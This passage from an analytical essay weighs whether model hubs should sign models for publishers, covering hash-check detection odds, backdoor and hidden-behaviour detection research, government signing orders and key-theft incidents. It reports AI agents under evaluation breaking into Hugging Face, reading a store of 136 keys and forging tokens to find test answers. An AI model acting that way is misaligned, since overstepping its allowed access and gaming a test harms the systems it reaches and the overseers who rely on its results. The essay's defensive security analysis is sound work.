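The signature can also serve as evidence. Suppose a user finds that their copy of Larch's model differs from the one Larch released. If the copy is unsigned, the hub can say that somebody changed it after the download. If it has a valid hub signature, somebody who could use the hub's signing system must have signed those exact files. The hub could still say that a thief signed them, or that they came from Larch's account.

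This evidence is stronger with a catalog key, because the signature is in the hub's own name. With a platform-held key, the hub would sign the altered weights in Larch's name, and Larch would have to convince people that it never had the key.

### The chance that somebody notices

A user can detect a substitution by comparing the hash of the download with one from an independent source, such as Larch's website. Suppose that k users receive altered weights and that each of them makes this comparison with probability c, independently of the others. One user fails to compare with probability 1 − c, and all k fail with probability (1 − c)^k. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore

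1 − (1 − c)^k

| Users who receive altered weights | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 40 | 4% | 33% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one user in a hundred compares hashes, a hub that altered a model for everyone would almost certainly be caught, but it could alter the model for five people with less than a 5% chance of being caught.

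The formula probably overstates the users' chance of detecting a false file. A hub can choose targets who seem unlikely to check, and a hundred employees who share one download give only one chance to compare files. Someone who finds a mismatch may also assume that the download went wrong and try again, and the hub could then send the true file.

A user who expects to be a target can do much better than 1% by comparing the hash every time, as long as the hub doesn't control the hash's source.

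If the hub has to log its signatures publicly and Larch checks the log with probability w, the chance that somebody notices becomes 1 − (1 − w)(1 − c)^k. With w at 50% and c at 1%, the chance is 50.5% for a single target, compared with 1% without the log. If Larch never checks it, w is zero and the log doesn't change the chance.

### Why altered weights are hard to recognise

Without a true hash, a user would have to find the alteration in the model's behaviour or in its weights. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Khilar puts the vocabulary of a small model at about fifty thousand tokens, the units of text it reads, and a trigger can be several tokens long. A three-token trigger could be any of 125 trillion combinations (50,000³), which would take about four years to test at a million a second.

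Better methods narrow the search. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often activates the backdoor, and that backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to plant the backdoor. Its scanner uses both findings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

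The scanner is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied answers, such as different pieces of insecure code. It may also be less reliable when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's generated text would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

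Detectors that do well on a standard test may not do well on other backdoors. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had achieved perfect scores on one set of language models and tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The worst detector did little better than guessing. Researchers in their programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that clean models pick up by accident during training. These can cause false alarms, so a detector's warning would not prove that a hub had tampered with the weights.

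A government might also want a model that was always slightly biased, with no trigger. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to them, then had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the most helpful extra tool. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so an agent using a newer model would probably do better. But the agent was looking for a hidden behaviour, and an ordinary user has no reason to look for one.

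A trusted copy of the model from before the alteration helps investigators. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with the clean model they came from. Their best method listed a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its top ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. However, every method they tried failed against at least one attempt at evasion, and an investigator who didn't know the hidden behaviour would still have to work out which of the listed words mattered.

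Such methods are mainly useful to a hub's users after comparing hashes has revealed a substitution, because the methods can help show what the change does.

### Can a government make a platform sign?

The best-known attempt concerned an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone but did not know its passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. iPhones accept only software updates that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not install its own.

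On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help the FBI search a locked iPhone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable the phone's auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays between attempts. It suggested that Apple provide a signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run only on that phone.

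Apple asked the court to cancel the order. Good Morning America's *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case* (2016) quotes a filing in which Apple's lawyers argued that the government wanted a power to undermine the security of hundreds of millions of people. MacRumors' *New York Judge Rules U.S. Government Can't Force Apple to Unlock* (2016) reports that Apple won a similar dispute in New York on 29 February, over a phone seized in a drug case. The judge ruled that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law the FBI was also relying on in California, did not allow the government to force Apple to help.

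The California case ended without a decision on that question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the government told the court on 28 March that it had got into the phone without Apple's help. The next day, the magistrate judge cancelled the order and denied both sides' motions as moot (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*).

The order directed Apple to provide what a targeted substitution needs, a valid signature on a special version of its software for one device. But the FBI already had the phone, its user was dead, and the government made the demand in public. An order to a hub would probably involve secretly changing software on a living person's computer, which would raise legal questions that the Apple case did not.

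No later order to sign altered software appears to have become public, and none seems to have involved a model hub. The lack of public orders is weak evidence that governments haven't tried, because they can make such demands in secret. A British dispute over access to data, rather than signing, shows how long that secrecy can last.

Apple offered an optional iCloud feature that kept the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple could not read the data even if a court ordered it to. Britain served Apple with a technical capability notice, a legal order to maintain the ability to provide access. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years, until a tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026.

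The tribunal's judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describes a letter from two members of the US Congress about the restrictions on Apple. According to the letter, Britain let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but forbade it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027.

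The British case weakens Murphy's argument that a company is safest when it can truthfully say "can't". Apple had made itself unable to read the data, and the government responded by demanding that it be able to. A government might likewise tell a hub to keep the power to sign for its publishers, though it is unclear whether British law would allow that. The public could at least see that Apple had withdrawn the feature, and a hub would also find it hard to hide that it had stopped accepting publishers' own signatures.

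Keeping the signing key in secure hardware wouldn't stop a government from forcing a hub to sign. Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a blog post written during their 2016 dispute, points out that a government can demand a copy of a key, as the US did with the email provider Lavabit. If the hardware prevents copying, the government can order the company to sign with the key.

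### Witnesses who sign before the user accepts

The same post proposes witness cosigning, in which a device accepts an update only if the maker and a minimum number of independent witnesses have signed it. The witnesses could be other companies, campaign groups or large customers, preferably in many countries, so that no single government could force enough of them to sign.

For models, it could work like this:

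1. Larch or the hub sends the signed manifest for version 2 of Larch's model to the witnesses.
2. Each witness checks that it hasn't seen a different manifest for version 2, publishes the new one and signs it.
3. The hub delivers the model with the collected signatures.
4. The user's software counts the valid witness signatures and refuses the model if there are too few.

To send one person altered weights, a hub would have to show the witnesses a second manifest for version 2. The witnesses couldn't tell from the hashes which model had a backdoor, but they could see that version 2 had two manifests. If the hub called its altered copy "version 2.1" instead, people could ask why almost nobody had received that version.

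An ordinary public log also records both versions, but it gives less protection if the government can pressure the log's operators. Princeton CITP describes an attack in which a government makes the operators sign false entries and keep them secret, then cuts the target's device off from the internet so that it can't compare its entries with anyone else's. Witness cosigning still works on an isolated device because the witnesses' signatures arrive with the file and the device checks them before accepting it.

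The post presents a way to combine thousands of witness signatures into one that is quick to check. Finding the witnesses may be harder. Somebody would have to recruit organisations willing to respond to every release, and the software that loads models would have to require their signatures.

### The hubs' reply

Hubs can fairly reply that anyone who downloads an unsigned model today already trusts the hub to deliver the right files, since it could alter the weights without signing anything. If Larch was never going to sign, its users lose little when the hub signs for it, and they gain a way to check copies they get elsewhere. Users could be worse off if the signature made them stop comparing hashes, or if Larch would otherwise have signed.

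Concern for its reputation also discourages a hub from sending everyone a sabotaged model, because its business depends on users' trust and somebody would almost certainly notice. Reputation is a much weaker restraint on swapping the model only for targeted users, where the chance of discovery may be 1%. It does little to stop a rogue employee, and a hub acting under a court order could tell its users that it had no choice.

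Audits could help, depending on what the auditors examine. If a hub altered one of a million downloads, an auditor who checked 10,000 at random would have a 1% chance of including the altered one. The auditor would also need the files as users received them, since the hub could hand over clean copies. Comparing the number of signatures with the number of releases would be more effective. For that, the hub would have to log every use of the signing key in a record its staff can't edit, and a secret order might forbid it from showing the auditor that record.

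The law restrains hubs too. A hub that secretly delivered sabotaged weights could probably expect lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges, but the victim would first have to find out. A government could also use the law to force a hub to make the substitution. Even if the hub's contracts promise never to alter a publisher's model, that promise would not normally excuse it from obeying a valid court order.

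## What a break-in at the hub would expose

Even an honest hub could lose control of its signing keys to an intruder, who could then sign models in the name of any publisher the hub served. No model hub is known to have lost publishers' signing keys this way. The best evidence comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, which does not appear to hold such keys, and from software companies whose own signing systems were compromised.

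### What the July 2026 intrusion reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. They reached some internal datasets, several credentials that Hugging Face's services used, and several internal clusters of machines. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked the software it distributes and found it clean.

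Eleven days later Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. The customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking, according to a passage of the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some records of searches on the dataset server.

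The agents got further into the company's own systems. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the timeline, they obtained write permissions and read one secret store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations, aimed at stores of credentials and cluster keys. Delinea, which sells access-control software, gives the same two figures in its analysis, *Every credential was a read* (2026). It says the write access covered internal code repositories and that the agents never reached the hub's main production database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped.

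The outcome was good partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. An intruder who wanted to sabotage software might have tried to use the write permissions.

### If Hugging Face had held publishers' keys

Suppose Hugging Face had also kept a signing key for each of its publishers, including Larch, the small lab from earlier examples. We can only infer what would have happened to those keys, and the answer depends mostly on where the company had stored them.

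If the publishers' signing keys had been in the store with the 136 keys, the agents would have obtained all of them. Delinea argues that keeping so many secrets together was itself the weakness, because a single read exposed every one. Hugging Face could still have shut the intruders out on 13 July, but anyone who had copied Larch's signing key could have kept signing doctored models on their own computer and offering them on mirrors.

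If the keys had been behind the controls that refused the 84 operations, they would probably have been safe. A competent hub would presumably guard publishers' keys more closely than its everyday passwords, as Google says it does for Android developers. But the same company ran both the store that was breached and the one that resisted the attack, so a publisher would have had to trust it to keep the keys in the more secure one.

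The real break-in most closely resembles an attack on identity-based signing, as in the Kaggle prototype. According to Delinea, the secrets that the agents took included a key for signing identity tokens, which they used to forge tokens. Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets, and it replaced the key.

In the Kaggle design, an intruder with the hub's token-signing key could get a certificate in Larch's name without stealing a model-signing key. The false signatures would at least appear in the public logs, and the intruder could make them only until Sigstore stopped accepting the token key.

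Afterwards, Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. Delinea says the response was this broad because it is hard to prove what an intruder with shared, long-lived credentials did not reach. A company can replace its internal credentials by itself, but to replace publishers' signing keys, it would also have to get new public keys to everyone who had saved the old ones and sign the existing models again.

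Publishers' own signatures would have been useful after this break-in. Hugging Face's assurance about its public models rests on its own investigation, which its users can't repeat. If Larch had signed its model before uploading it, any user with Larch's public key could have confirmed that the files were intact. A hub's signature gives the same assurance only if the hub's key is safe, and after a break-in users would be unsure whether it was.

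### Stealing a key and misusing a signing service

In the NIST bulletin on code signing, Cooper and colleagues list the theft of a signing key and the signing of unauthorised code as separate threats. The usual defence against theft is a hardware security module, a device that stores a key and signs with it but never releases it. An intruder who takes over a server authorised to use the module can't copy the key, but can still get unauthorised code signed, because the module signs whatever that server sends.

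Esler (2012), in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, quotes Adobe's account of a break-in that year. Intruders took over a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs, and used it to request signatures for malicious programs the same way Adobe's genuine software got them. Adobe confirmed that the signing key had never left its hardware.

Adobe had limited the server's account to reading the source code of one product and, in the signing system, to requesting signatures. The right to request signatures was enough for the intruders, because the service evidently didn't check that the programs it signed belonged to that product. Adobe also admitted that the server's configuration fell short of company standards and that its usual checks had missed this.

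The two kinds of attack leave a hub with different problems:

| | The intruder copies the key | The intruder misuses the signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Does protected hardware prevent it? | Yes | No |
| When does the signing stop? | Never, though users' software can start rejecting the key | When the hub cuts off the intruder's access |
| Can the hub list the false signatures? | No, because the thief makes them elsewhere | Yes, if it keeps a log that the intruder can't alter |
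| What must the hub withdraw? | The key, and with it many genuine signatures | Only the false signatures, if the log is reliable |

Adobe withdrew many genuine signatures along with the false ones. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) announced that on 4 October the company would revoke the certificate for all code signed after 10 July, 86 days earlier, and that it was issuing a new certificate for the affected products. A hub that signed 1,000 uploads a day and revoked 86 days of signatures would invalidate the signatures on 86,000 models, nearly all of them genuine.

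A cut-off date also requires trustworthy dates on the signatures. Someone who has stolen a key can write any date into a new signature, so the date has to come from a separate timestamp service or a public log.

Revocation does nothing on a computer that doesn't check for it. A reader's comment below Esler's post quotes Adobe's finding that the malicious programs still ran on Windows after a user had marked the certificate as untrusted. Most software that loads models doesn't check signatures, so a hub that revoked a key would have to reach many of its users another way.

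### The packages signed at Red Hat

In August 2008, an intruder at Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux for businesses, got a small number of OpenSSH packages signed. The packages contained a Trojan horse and had a genuine Red Hat signature, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844*. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to other computers, so a tampered copy would be valuable to a spy or a thief. Red Hat did not explain how it stored the signing key, but its statement that the intruder was able to get packages signed suggests that the intruder misused the key rather than stole it.

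The intruder apparently never got the packages into Red Hat's official download service. Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008) therefore warned mainly people who got their packages elsewhere, and by 27 August nobody knew of any copies in circulation. People who get files from mirrors and other unofficial sources rely most on signatures, so a false signature endangers them most. The same would be true at a model hub for companies that load models from an internal archive and check the hub's signature instead of downloading again.

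Red Hat published a list of the tampered packages and a script, signed by its security team, that searched a computer for them. A model hub would need to do something similar and sign its warnings with a separate key, because users would have little reason to believe a warning signed with a key that an intruder might have.

Intruders also got into the servers of Fedora, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors. Devil's Advocate Security's *RedHat System Compromise Results In Updated Signed OpenSSH packages* (2008) quotes Fedora's conclusion that nobody had used the signing key's passphrase during the intrusion and that its servers did not store the passphrase. Fedora replaced the key anyway, which is a sensible precaution for a project with one key. A hub that held a key for each publisher would have to decide whether to replace thousands of them.

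### One old key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that US officials and others link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group had a Microsoft key from 2016 that signed login tokens, so it could make a token for any account it wanted to read. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

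The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens, it also worked for company and government accounts, and gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. A hub that kept a separate key for each publisher could have the same problem if a model loader accepted any of the hub's keys for any publisher, because a thief with one key could then sign for all of them.

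Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual activity in its mail system on 15 June through a detailed log available only with a more expensive licence, and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys too.

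Google's case for platform custody depends on large platforms guarding keys better than most publishers do. Microsoft had far more money and expertise than any small lab, yet it lost a key it should already have retired. But the Board found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked, and it judged the intrusion preventable. A publisher choosing a custodian should therefore ask how the custodian stores and replaces keys, since a company's size is a poor guide to either.

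### What publishers lose

Publishers lose secrets too, as the app keys on GitHub and the 2022 leak of Android phone makers' keys showed.

They also lose access tokens, as happened in the attack on Ultralytics. After the July break-in, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens. According to GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, the agents had also used publicly exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

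Letting a hub hold the signing keys protects publishers against losing them, but it makes a leaked upload token more dangerous. If the hub signs everything uploaded from an account, it will also sign what a thief uploads with a stolen token.

Most of these losses affected one publisher at a time, but a shared weakness can affect many. VentureBeat reported that a self-spreading attack in May 2026 put valid provenance on 639 malicious versions of npm packages.

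### Two hundred small losses or one large one

Suppose a hub has 10,000 publishers (all figures here are invented). If each publisher holds its own key and has a 2% chance a year of having it stolen, thieves get an average of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 keys a year. If the hub holds all the keys and has a 0.5% chance a year of a break-in that exposes them all, the average is 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 keys a year.

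By this measure the hub is four times safer, but no year would actually have the average of 50 lost keys. With the hub, no keys are lost in 199 years out of 200, and all 10,000 are lost in the remaining year. If publishers hold their own keys and lose them independently, the standard deviation of their yearly losses is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the total would almost always be fairly close to 200.

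| | Publishers hold their keys | The hub holds them all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stolen keys a year | 200 | 50 |
| Number in about 95% of years | 172 to 228 | 0 |
| Number in a year with a hub break-in | About 200, as usual | 10,000 |
| Chance that Larch's key is stolen within ten years | 18% | 5% |

Larch has good reason to prefer the hub, since its chance of losing a key within ten years falls from about 18% to about 5%. Every other publisher can reason the same way. But together they create a new risk, because a company that uses models from twenty publishers could find all twenty signatures worthless after a single break-in at the hub.

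The averages would be enough to answer the question if each stolen key did the same harm however many others were stolen with it. One reason to doubt this is that recovery may take longer when many keys are stolen at once. Suppose that after a theft, staff must compare the publisher's models with trusted copies before users can rely on them again, and that they can do this for 20 publishers a day. If 200 thefts are spread over a year, there is no queue and each recovery takes about a day, so the total disruption is about 200 publisher-days a year.

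If 10,000 publishers' keys were stolen at once, the hub would take 500 days to check them all, and the average publisher would wait 250 days. That is 2.5 million publisher-days, or 12,500 a year after multiplying by the 0.5% annual chance of a break-in, which is more than 60 times the 200 a year when publishers hold their own keys. If the hub could check 1,000 publishers a day, its yearly figure would fall to about 250. A hub that wants to hold keys therefore needs a fast, rehearsed recovery process as well as secure key storage.

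Counting keys also gives a student's first model the same weight as Meta's Llama. Suppose 100 large publishers account for 90% of downloads and each has a 0.2% chance of losing its key, while the other 9,900 still have a 2% chance. Thieves would still get about 198 keys a year, but the share of downloads affected would average 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%, which is less than the hub's 0.5%. The hub could therefore be safer for small publishers but riskier for large ones.

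The hub's 0.5% chance of a break-in would also probably rise once it held the keys, because a store of 10,000 publishers' keys is worth far more effort to an attacker than one lab's laptop. The Board notes that the group behind the Microsoft intrusion had tried to steal authentication keys before, and that researchers link the group to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, a company whose login devices tens of millions of people used. If the hub's chance of a break-in rose to 2%, the averages would be equal and the hub would have no advantage left.

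The hub is more likely than a publisher to notice a theft. Hugging Face shut its intruders out within three days, although Delinea reports that Hugging Face's monitoring failed to alert the on-call staff as early as it should have. A small lab might never find out that somebody had copied its key. If thieves could use a lab's key for 300 days but a hub cancelled stolen keys within 10, the yearly averages would be 200 × 300 = 60,000 key-days for the publishers and 50 × 10 = 500 for the hub. Microsoft's experience suggests that a hub might take longer than 10 days.

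### Making the large loss smaller

A hub could divide the keys among 100 separate stores with 100 keys in each. If each store independently had a 0.5% chance of a break-in each year, the average would still be 50 stolen keys a year, but a typical break-in would expose 100 publishers instead of 10,000. The chance of at least one break-in a year would rise to 39%. The stores would need different administrators and credentials so that an intruder in one couldn't easily reach the rest. At Hugging Face, the agents got from one internal cluster into several others.

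Separate key stores don't stop an intruder from misusing a signing service that can reach all of them, so the hub also needs limits on what it will sign. Cooper and colleagues suggest that two or more trusted people might have to approve a signature. A hub's staff could hardly do this for thousands of uploads a day, but Larch releases only a few models a year and could approve each one from a phone. The approval would have to go directly to the signing hardware, because an intruder on an ordinary server could falsely report that Larch had agreed.

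This kind of approval is already close to giving Larch a key of its own. Under a two-signature rule, or with a signing key split so that Larch's share is always needed, an intruder who took everything the hub had still could not sign as any of the 10,000 publishers.
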